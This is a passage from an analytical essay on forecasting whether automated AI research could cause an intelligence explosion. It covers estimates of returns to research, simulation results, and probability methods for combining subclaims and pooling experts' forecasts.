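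Most of these combinations put the loop below the threshold today, and those that put it above rely on the fourfold uplift. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun also suggests a weak loop. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than gains from paying people do. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains so far fall short of what an intelligence explosion would require, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

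### What counts as research effort

The value of r depends on what a study counts as an input. Suppose that doubling both researchers and compute eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency once. If research effort includes both inputs, r is 1. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the researchers alone multiplies effort by only 2^0.55, so efficiency doubles 0.55 times, and r is 0.55 if research effort means labour alone. A reader who saw only the two values of r might think that one forecaster expected progress to accelerate and the other expected it to fade, even though both made the same assumptions.

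Cunningham and colleagues count staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because they want to know what happens when AI adds researchers while the stock of chips stays about the same. Older studies of other industries often count all research spending.

The 1.9 in the table comes from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured labour by counting authors on research papers. The formula defines effort more broadly, so the 1.07 it gives with their figure is not an estimate of the loop's actual strength, though the calculation is useful for seeing how sensitive the result is to r.

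A study that counts authors has to decide where the field's boundaries lie. It may miss people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, or include people who contributed nothing. Either mistake distorts r if the number of people wrongly left out or included grew at a different rate from the rest.

### The pace after full automation

The calculation becomes simpler if AI does all the research. An AI company that halves the compute needed to run its models can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort is then proportional to efficiency, so a × b is 1 and progress accelerates if r is above 1. This is the condition behind the subclaim RETURNS.

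Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(−λ(1 − 1/r)) times as long as the last. Small differences in r add up over many doublings. The following figures take λ as 1 and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace that Chan and colleagues use:

| Returns to research | Ten doublings, in initial doubling times | Ten doublings, in years | Final pace compared with the start |
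|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24.6 | 9.2 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 27 |

With r at 0.8, the tenth doubling takes almost five times as long as the first. With r at 1.2, it takes about a third as long. But at 1.2, a thousandfold gain in efficiency only triples the pace, and making it ten times as fast would take a millionfold gain. So even with r above 1, a large speedup requires many doublings before efficiency reaches a limit.

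Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then simulated how far the acceleration might go. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with theirs and with others, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

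| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |

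Ho and Whitfill studied a third field, for which their 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Their central estimates for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but only the interval for language models excludes values below 1. The difference between 0.8 and 1.2 greatly affects the forecast, but it is smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

The true r could be lower than these figures, because compute was growing alongside research effort, and some of the gains that the studies credit to researchers may have depended on larger training runs. It could also be higher, because most studies leave out improvements made after pretraining. And if one brilliant researcher can do things that no number of mediocre ones can, better models will add more to research effort than you would expect from counting them.

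Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results across the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast as it is now after about 8.5 doublings, or a 370-fold gain in efficiency. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, that takes about 17 months.

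A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months and a 3,900-fold gain. If λ is 0.5, it takes 44 months and a gain of about 15 million. So two forecasters can agree that r is well above 1 and still disagree about whether progress could become ten times as fast before the improvements run out.

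The tenfold pace also applies only to software. If training compute kept growing at its current rate, effective compute would grow only about five or six times as fast as it does now. But the 17-month figure starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate speedup when AI takes over the research.

### Simulations of the loop

Davidson and Houlden include that jump. Their simulation has four main inputs: the initial speedup from automating AI research, the returns to research, the gain from adding parallel labour, and how much further software can improve. They repeatedly draw random values for these inputs to get a range of outcomes.

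The summary by Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, gives about a 60% chance that the acceleration would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means the amount that software and compute together have produced per year recently, though in the simulation all of the progress has to come from software.

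The 20% is roughly the probability of a tenfold speedup that lasts most of a year. A brief tenfold speedup would be more likely. Both probabilities assume that AI has automated AI research, so a forecaster who thinks that is 40% likely would multiply 40% by 20% to get 8%, then add the probability she gives to reaching the same speedup by other routes.

In the Effective Altruism Forum version, Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The distance to the limits is especially speculative. For that input, they asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of the two accepted that the true uncertainty about the limits is far wider than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. If the range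 also extended further down, small outcomes would become more likely too.

Davidson and Houlden quote Greenblatt's guess about what a millionfold gain in software might do. A company that started with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, might end up with 30 million. Each would think 120 times as fast as a person and be far more capable than any human expert.

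All of this assumes that only software improves. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add other kinds of research and the rest of the economy. Progress in one field raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. They find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this, as long as automation advances fast enough.

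The extra loops matter because they can bring the total strength over the threshold even when the software loop is weak. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the loops add together, so if the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic ones must supply the other 0.44. With the same capability response of 6.5, they would supply that much if each point on Epoch's index led companies to spend about 7% more on compute, assuming that chip prices don't rise. Companies may well increase spending that much, since the revenue of AI companies has been growing about threefold a year. But this loop depends on new chips, so the acceleration would take years. The simulation's six-year result also starts from full automation of software research, so it doesn't help predict when that will happen.

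### How long each trip round the loop takes

In the equation for research, every improvement helps with the next one immediately, but in practice a new model has to finish training first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle of the loop the "generation time" and argues that forecasters have neglected it.

Ord discusses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years there have been infinitely many doublings. Infinitely many can fit into four years only because each step is shorter than the last. If every step took at least three months, at most 16 could fit, and capability would be finite no matter how much each step added.

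Ord proves that capability can become infinite in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. He thinks this is very unlikely. But progress can accelerate for a long time without that. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. Ord finds it plausible that AI research will speed up as machines replace people, settle into much faster exponential growth once generation times stop shrinking, and eventually level off.

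(Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. With λ at 1, returns to research of 1.2 correspond to an exponent of 1.17, and returns of 0.8 to an exponent of 0.75. Both versions have a threshold of 1.)

Generation time can matter a lot even for a forecast that stops at ten times the current pace. At that pace, efficiency doubles about every two weeks in Chan and colleagues' equation, much less time than a long training run takes. Suppose a company releases a new model to its own researchers every three months, and AI researchers don't improve between releases. With the same λ and β, the company reaches the tenfold pace after about 27 months instead of 17. Some improvements, such as a way to run existing models more cheaply, would help before the next release, so the real delay might be shorter. The delay would be longer if a new model could use only the ideas that existed when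 its training began.

### More AI researchers or better ones

Treating research effort as a single quantity implies, oddly, that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

He separates two kinds of improvement. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Research needs every kind of task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, the tasks that only people can do will limit progress. As AI learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work unless efficiency also improves. Each kind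 of improvement has its own returns to research, and acceleration continues only if both returns are above 1.

Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07. The work AI can do with a given amount of compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The quantity he estimates is nearly the same as r in the earlier estimates, except that he cares more about the compute needed to run models than the compute needed to train them.

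His estimate for capability is 3.45. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of tasks in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to compute. He then divides the resulting growth rate by the growth of research staff, after adjusting for how well other work can make up for the tasks AI can't do.

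Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different input values. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them and the capability condition in 85%, but both held in only 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too poor to support a precise probability. He considers the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck more robust, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

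That finding depends heavily on whether time horizons measure what AI can do in research. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Kirgis and colleagues' agents completed days of engineering but chose poor research methods, and a longer time horizon wouldn't necessarily fix that. If choosing methods well is a separate skill that improves slowly, 3.45 is too high and capability could be the bottleneck after all.

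The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, and AI in the model never quite automates all research. If AI did take over every task, the capability condition would no longer matter, but the returns for efficiency would still have to be above 1. The model counts judgement better than any human's as a gain in efficiency, though such judgement could speed up research in ways that cheaper AI would not.

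Most of the uncertainty about efficiency comes from how fast it is improving. According to Tadepalli, learning that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Sustained acceleration occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

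He combines four estimates of that number. In the highest, which is based on the falling price of running openly available models, efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year, implying returns of 1.4. In the lowest, which includes only improvements that help equally at every scale, efficiency grows about 9% a year. If compute stopped growing and only those improvements continued, returns would be about 0.1 and the loop would fade almost immediately.

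## The same credences on the parts, different credences in the whole

In Tadepalli's simulations, the efficiency condition held 56% of the time, the capability condition 85%, and both together 49%. A forecaster who knew only the first two figures could have worked out only that the third was between 41% and 56%. Multiplying the first two gives 48%, which happens to be close.

The range is much wider with more parts. Suppose two forecasters each give 80% to AUTOMATION, EFFORT, RETURNS, BOTTLENECKS and BREADTH, with each subclaim taken alone rather than conditional on the earlier ones. A survey that asked about the subclaims one at a time would show no disagreement. Yet one forecaster could be sure that at least one of the five is false while the other gives 80% to all of them being true, and both would be consistent with the laws of probability.

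### The Fréchet bounds

The probability that all five subclaims are true can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, so it is at most 80%.

For the lower limit, consider how the whole can fail. It fails if at least one subclaim is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of failure. Five failures at 20% each add up to 100%, so the whole could have a probability of zero. In general, for n subclaims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

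max(0, p₁ + p₂ + ... + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ)

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, and both can be reached. The whole has a probability of zero if exactly one of the five subclaims is false in every possible future, and each is equally likely to be the false one. It has a probability of 80% if the subclaims are always all true or all false.

| Credence in each of five subclaims | Lowest for the whole | If independent | Highest for the whole |
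|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 8% | 60% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |

If each subclaim gets 95%, treating them as independent gives almost the lowest possible probability that all of them are true, so dependence can raise that probability but barely lower it. If each gets 80%, dependence can raise or lower it a lot.

### Shared causes

A forecaster who thinks the five subclaims have nothing to do with one another multiplies 80% by itself five times and gets 33%. Suppose another forecaster thinks that one unknown fact about AI affects all five. With probability 0.7 the fact is favourable, and each subclaim then has a 95% chance of being true. Otherwise each has a 45% chance. Each subclaim taken alone still gets 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45, or 80%. But if the subclaims are independent once the fact is known, the probability of all five is

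0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵ = 0.542 + 0.006 = 0.55

The probability of the whole rises from 33% to 55% without any change in the probabilities of the parts. If AUTOMATION turns out true, the probability that the fact is favourable rises from 70% to 83%, and the probability of EFFORT rises from 80% to 87%. As each further subclaim turns out true, the probability of the next one rises to 91%, then 93%, then 94%. This forecaster needs these conditional probabilities of the subclaims for the chain rule.

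A plausible shared cause in AI research is how well AI's skill at checkable tasks, such as coding, carries over to other tasks, such as choosing a research question. If it carries over well, AI is more likely to take over all of AI research, which favours AUTOMATION, and more likely to be good at biology or law, which favours BREADTH. Each additional AI researcher would also contribute more, which favours EFFORT.

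Another shared cause is whether small experiments predict what will work at large scale. If they do, researchers need less compute and can learn more from the chips they have, which would make both BOTTLENECKS and RETURNS more likely to be true.

Few causes affect all five subclaims equally, so 55% is on the high side. If the favourable fact matters for only two of them and the others are independent, the credence in the whole is 35%. It rises to 40% if the fact matters for three, and 47% if it matters for four. So a forecaster who says the subclaims "are all correlated" still has to say which ones are correlated and how strongly.

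Dependence can also be negative. For example, it is unclear how much of today's research effort comes from AI agents. If they already contribute a lot, companies evidently know how to turn chips into research effort, so EFFORT looks more likely. But recent progress then took more research effort, which implies lower returns to research, so RETURNS looks less likely.

Suppose the agents are equally likely to be contributing a lot or a little. If they contribute a lot, EFFORT has a probability of 95% and RETURNS 65%, and if they contribute a little, the two figures swap. The probability of both subclaims is then 62%, compared with 64% if they were independent. The drop is small because each subclaim has an overall probability of 80%, and two claims at 80% can't have a joint probability below 60%. Negative dependence between one pair of likely subclaims changes the credence in the whole much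 less than a cause that all five share.

The effect is reversed when only one of several routes has to succeed. Eight independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 57% chance that at least one works. Suppose instead that we have a 20% chance of being in a world where each route has a 40% chance, and that otherwise each has a 2.5% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 34%, because successes tend to occur together.

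Ignoring dependence can lead to large errors, as forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election show. FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 23.0% chance of winning Pennsylvania and a 16.5% chance of winning Wisconsin, and he won both. Chance's *Epic Fail?* warns against multiplying these figures, which would give a 3.8% chance of winning both states. The Fréchet bounds allow a chance as high as 16.5%, and a polling error that hid Trump's support in one state would probably hide it in the other.

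According to Quartz's *The polls didn't fail, we just chose to ignore the math*, Reuters gave Hillary Clinton a 90% chance of winning because it ignored such shared errors, while FiveThirtyEight allowed for them and gave her about 70%. Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium assumed that polling errors were correlated, but far too weakly, according to *Why election models didn't predict Trump's victory*. Nautilus' *The Devil in the Polling Data* found that very small changes in the polls' shared error caused large swings in the probability of winning. Forecasters of AI research have even less data, because there are no past takeoffs from which to estimate how their subclaims are correlated.

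### How to ask about dependence

Five subclaims can turn out in 32 combinations of true and false, so fully describing a forecaster's beliefs about them would take 31 probabilities (the last follows because they add up to 100%). Nobody can supply that many by judgement. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews the research on getting experts to judge dependence. Two approaches suit a forecast of this size.

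One option is to ask for conditional probabilities in order. How likely is AUTOMATION? If it happens, how likely is EFFORT? If both happen, how likely is RETURNS? This takes only five numbers. If a forecaster answers 80% every time, she is either claiming that the subclaims are independent or forgetting the condition, and it is worth asking her which.

A forecaster who claims that her subclaims are independent should be asked what she would think of the others if a subclaim she considers likely turned out to be false. This can reveal dependence that she would miss if she only imagined the subclaim being true. In the shared-cause example, learning that BREADTH is true raises the credence in AUTOMATION from 80% to 87%, a change so small that many people wouldn't notice it in their own judgement, while learning that BREADTH is false lowers it to 54%.

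The other approach is to ask for probabilities within named worlds. The forecaster picks a likely shared cause, such as whether skill on checkable tasks carries over, and describes each outcome concretely enough that she could later tell which one had happened. She gives a probability for each world and then for each subclaim within each world, which makes eleven numbers if there are two worlds. To get the probability of the whole, she multiplies the subclaim probabilities within each world and averages the products, weighted by how likely the worlds are.

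This works only if the named cause accounts for most of the dependence. She can test that by supposing she already knows that the skill carries over. If news about AUTOMATION would still change her mind about BREADTH, something else connects them, and she needs to name another cause or use a conditional probability for that pair.

Named worlds are usually easier to think about when one cause dominates, because the forecaster imagines one surprise instead of four successes in a row. Conditional probabilities are better when the subclaims follow one another in time and each would provide its own evidence.

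A question about an extreme case can expose a bad assumption. In 2020, FiveThirtyEight's election model gave Trump only a 60% chance of winning the election in the scenarios where he won California, a strongly Democratic state. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) calls that far too low and conjectures that the model added large independent errors. A forecaster could similarly ask how likely the other four subclaims are if AI does nearly all AI research by the end of 2027, two years early. If she still answers 80% for each, her model probably has too little dependence between the subclaims.

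### Averaging the parts and averaging the wholes

Forecasters can also agree on the whole while disagreeing about every part. Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 0.9 to AI automating AI research, and 0.1 to an intelligence explosion if that happens. An economist gives 0.1 to the first and 0.9 to the second. Both then give a probability of 0.09 to automation followed by an explosion.

| | Automation | Explosion given automation | Both |
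|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Economist | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Averaging the last column gives 9%. But averaging each part first and then multiplying the averages gives 50% of 50%, or 25%, which is nearly three times what either expert believes.

The gap arises because the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures whether people who give a high number to one part also give a high number to the other. Here the engineer is 0.4 above the average on automation and 0.4 below it on the explosion, and the economist is the reverse, so the covariance is −0.16 and the average of the wholes is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If the engineer had given 0.9 to both parts and the economist 0.1 to both, the average of the wholes would have been 0.41, but averaging the parts first would still have given 0.25.

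*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the same problem with votes. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. One doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the measure would work, and the third thinks the loss would be too great, so all three vote against giving up the pay rise. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the group votes on the conditions instead, it has to give up the pay rise.

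List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent by overruling the majority on at least one question. They prove that no procedure meeting a few modest conditions avoids the problem in general.

Their theorem covers yes-or-no judgements and explicitly leaves out credences, which can avoid the problem. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of everyone's probabilities, so no one person has to dictate the result. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that if the weights are the same for every event, the group's probabilities are always coherent, and its probability for any event depends only on its members' probabilities for that event.

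But linear pooling doesn't preserve independence. Suppose both experts think that whether the feedback loop is strong enough for an explosion is independent of whether automation happens. The linear pool gives 50% to automation, 50% to a strong loop and 9% to both. The probability of a strong loop given automation is then 9% divided by 50%, or 18%, so automation is evidence against a strong loop in the pool, although neither expert thinks it is.

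This is because automation would be a reason to trust the engineer, who expected it, over the economist, who did not. The engineer's other opinions would then count for more in the pool, including her view that the loop is weak. The 25% comes from multiplying the two averages as if the two claims were still independent.

No ordinary way of pooling avoids this entirely. Dietrich and List credit the proof for linear pooling to Carl Wagner in 1984. They report that *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis* (Genest and Wagner, 1987) extended it to a much wider class of methods, except those in which one person's opinion decides everything. However, Dietrich and List doubt that a pool should always preserve independence. Preserving it matters when the independence reflects how the world works, as when two processes have no causal connection, but two events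 may also be independent in everyone's opinion by accident.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

The main alternative to linear pooling is logarithmic pooling. With n people weighted equally, it multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

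Suppose one forecaster gives a tenfold speedup a 60% chance and another gives it 2%. The linear pool is 31%. The odds are 1.5 and about 0.02, and their geometric mean is 0.175, so the logarithmic pool is 15%. It is lower because, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) puts it, the method takes experts seriously when they assign low probabilities. A single forecast of 0% would make the logarithmic pool zero, whereas the linear pool of two forecasts can't fall below half of the higher one.

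Logarithmic pooling also handles new evidence better. Suppose both forecasters learn something that is four times as likely if the speedup is coming than if it isn't. The 60% becomes 86%, and the 2% becomes 7.5%. The linear pool of these new figures is 47%, but updating the old linear pool of 31% gives 64%. The logarithmic pool is 41% whether the forecasters update before or after pooling. Dietrich and List consider this a good reason to prefer it when everyone has the same information, since otherwise someone could change the group's opinion by choosing when to reveal a fact.

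On real forecasts, too, logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling, according to work by Satopää and others cited in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the geometric mean of odds a good default for forecasters who are about equally well informed, but notes that Toby Ord and others have objected to it and accepts that there are exceptions.

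The weakness of geometric pooling is that the result depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. The engineer and the economist both think automation and a strong loop are independent, and both give the combination 9%. If they pool only their probabilities for whether automation and an explosion both happen, the result is also 9%. If they pool three outcomes (no automation, automation without an explosion, and both), the probability of both is 19%. If they also distinguish strong from weak loops in worlds without automation, it is 25%.

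The 25% arises because subclaims that every forecaster considers fully independent remain so under logarithmic pooling, a property that *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) calls factorization preservation. This doesn't contradict Genest and Wagner, whose result concerns independence between any two events, including complicated combinations of the subclaims. But it means anyone using logarithmic pooling should fix the list of outcomes before seeing people's numbers. Linear pooling avoids that problem, because adding or splitting other events can't change the pooled probability of a given event.

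Neither method is right when forecasters have separate private evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each moves to 80% after seeing evidence that the other hasn't seen. Both kinds of average give 80%, but the two people together have more evidence than either has alone. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, each multiplies the odds by 4, so the combined odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 94%. Dietrich and List call this multiplicative pooling. It could matter for forecasts of AI research speedup if staff at different companies had seen separate internal results, but it would make the combined forecast too extreme if they had mostly read the same public benchmarks.

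### Choosing what to pool

Pooling the parts makes sense when each expert knows one part better than the others do. Suppose the engineer has spent years testing AI agents and has only a vague impression of the returns to research, while the economist has measured returns in several industries but rarely used an agent. Then the best estimate for the probability of automation is close to the engineer's 90%, and the best estimate for the probability of an explosion given automation is close to the economist's 90%. Multiplying these gives about 81%, although both experts put the whole at 9%.

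Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, would call this agreement on 9% spurious, because the two experts don't agree on the reasons for it. Pooling only their final probabilities would lose what each expert knew. We can instead give the engineer more weight on the probability of automation and the economist more weight on the probability of an explosion given automation, then combine the two pooled probabilities with the chain rule, which works for any two such numbers. If we varied the weights this way while linearly pooling complete sets of probabilities, the results might not add up.

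In Dietrich and List's version of pooling the parts, a group first pools its members' probabilities for the basic events and then calculates the probabilities of their combinations. The second step requires an estimate of how strongly the basic events are correlated, which the group can also get by pooling its members' views. If the group simply multiplies the pooled probabilities, it implicitly assumes that the events are independent.

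Pooling the wholes is better when each person's numbers come from a single view of how AI works. Perhaps the engineer thinks that AI research is mostly coding, so it is easy to automate, but automating it won't produce the insights needed for an explosion. The economist may think that AI research requires great judgement, so automation is unlikely, but an AI capable of it would be capable of almost anything. They then disagree only about how much judgement AI research requires, and each person's answer raises one of their numbers and lowers the other. The 25% would combine the engineer's reason for expecting automation with the economist's reason for expecting an explosion, though these contradict each other.

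What to believe if automation arrives depends on the same question. Updating the linear pool on automation arriving gives an explosion an 18% chance, because the engineer, who predicted automation, gets more weight. Averaging the experts' conditional probabilities gives 50%. The 18% is reasonable if being right about automation is a sign of being right about the loop, and the 50% if the two require separate knowledge.

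Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, about Carlsmith's six conditions for an existential catastrophe from AI. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their median answers from May 2023 as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole was 1%, about five times as high. The gap may have arisen partly because superforecasters who gave one condition a high probability tended to do the same for the others. Some may also have judged a condition without assuming that the earlier ones held, or judged the whole separately from the parts, so the gap alone doesn't show which figure is better.

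The superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith partly resembles the engineer's with the economist. They gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three conditions, which concern whether AI companies will build and want to use such systems and whether making them safe will be hard. They gave much lower probabilities to the last three, which concern whether the systems would do enormous damage and take power permanently. Averaging the two figures for each condition and then multiplying gives 2%, while averaging the two totals, his 5% and their 1%, gives 3%, so the choice of method makes little difference here. The result depends far more on whose figures are used for which conditions. Combining the superforecasters' figures for the first three with Carlsmith's for the last three gives 10%, while the reverse gives 0.1%.

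AUTOMATION and RETURNS rest on largely separate evidence, so it is reasonable to pool forecasters' probabilities for each one separately, giving each expert more weight on the subclaim they have studied. AUTOMATION and BREADTH both depend on how well skill on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, and a forecaster's answers to them probably reflect a single opinion about that. For this pair, it is safer to ask each forecaster for the probability that both are true and pool those answers.

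## Subclaims that are each plausible but cannot all be true

Some sets of subclaims contradict one another even though each subclaim has good evidence behind it. Consider three claims about the same few years of AI research:

- LABOUR: AI multiplies research labour many times while compute stays roughly fixed.
- EXPERIMENTS: Progress needs experiments near the scale of the largest training runs, and compute strictly limits how many a company can run.
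- TENFOLD: AI progress becomes ten times faster.

Any two of these subclaims are compatible. If LABOUR and EXPERIMENTS are true, millions of AI researchers wait for the same chips and progress barely speeds up. If LABOUR and TENFOLD are true, researchers have learned to make do with small experiments. If EXPERIMENTS and TENFOLD are true, the company has bought enough compute to run about ten times as many large experiments. But all three cannot be true, because that would require running ten times as many large experiments on the same chips.

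Readers can easily end up believing all three. Chan and colleagues support LABOUR with their estimate that one company's compute could sustain an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. They calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, on the condition that no other bottleneck emerges. They also say the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need more compute as the largest training runs grow. A reader who remembers the workforce and the tenfold pace but forgets the condition may also accept EXPERIMENTS.

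### How high the credences can go

The expected number of true claims is the sum of the three credences, just as the expected number of heads in three coin tosses is the sum of three probabilities. At most two of the claims can be true, so

P(LABOUR) + P(EXPERIMENTS) + P(TENFOLD) ≤ 2

The Fréchet bounds give the same limit. If there is a 5% chance that all three claims are true, the limit rises to 2.05.

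Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to LABOUR, 70% to EXPERIMENTS and 80% to TENFOLD. Someone could sell her a bet on each claim that pays $1 if the claim is true, at prices she thinks fair. She would pay $2.30 in total and get back at most $2, because the three claims can't all be true. If she wants to keep her first two credences, she has to lower TENFOLD to 50% or less.

If n claims can't all be true, coherent credences in them add up to at most n − 1, so the average credence is at most 1 − 1/n. That limit is 67% for three claims, 80% for five and 90% for ten. A long list of claims can therefore be impossible as a whole even when each claim deserves 90% credence.

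The philosopher Henry Kyburg's 1961 lottery paradox is an extreme case. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who believes whatever is at least 99% likely will believe that each ticket will lose and also that one of them will win. Her credences that each ticket will lose are still coherent, because they add up to 999 and exactly 999 tickets will lose. The contradiction appears only when she turns these high credences into plain beliefs.

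David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox is about an author who believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. This is reasonable too, because if a book makes 100 independent claims, each 98% likely to be true, there is an 87% chance that at least one is false. The forecaster with a total of 2.3 has a worse problem than either of these people, because her credences contradict each other even if she never turns them into beliefs.

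Tadepalli's simulations show a milder case. The median returns were 1.07 for efficiency and 2.01 for capability, both above the threshold of 1. But the feedback loop depends on the lower of the two returns in each simulation, and the median of those lower values was 0.99. He points out that the data are far too noisy for the gap between 0.99 and 1.07 to mean anything, but looking only at the two separate medians would make anyone too confident that the loop sustains itself.

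### How well labour can replace compute

EXPERIMENTS treats compute as a strict limit, but economists would ask how strict it is. They often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If K is compute, L is research labour and the two have equal weight, the pace of algorithmic progress is

Y = [½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, the measure used earlier for code and other research work. The formula would divide by zero at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, which is the square root of K × L when the weights are equal.

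Start with K and L both at 1, then raise labour to 1,000 and leave compute alone. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent on each input is −1, so the pace is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. The other elasticities give very different results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 30 |
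| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

When the elasticity σ is below 1, no amount of labour can raise the pace above 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting level. With a thousand times the labour and fixed compute, a tenfold pace needs an elasticity of about 0.83 or more. EXPERIMENTS, read strictly, implies an elasticity near zero.

If a forecaster finds σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 equally plausible, averaging them gives a result that neither view predicts. At the average of 1.25, a thousand times the labour makes progress 96 times as fast. The result also depends on notation. Some writers use the exponent ρ = (σ − 1)/σ instead of σ, which turns the same two values into −1 and 0.5. At their average of −0.25, the same increase in labour makes progress 8 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would therefore look easy to reach or out of reach depending on which symbol the forecaster averaged.

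The forecaster should keep both models and give each a weight. If the weights are equal, she thinks it equally likely that a thousand times the labour would double the pace of research or multiply it by 266, so her probability that this much labour is enough for a tenfold speedup is 50%. If she then sees a result that is three times as likely under the second model as under the first, the second model's weight and her probability of a tenfold speedup both rise to 75%.

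### Two elasticities from the same data

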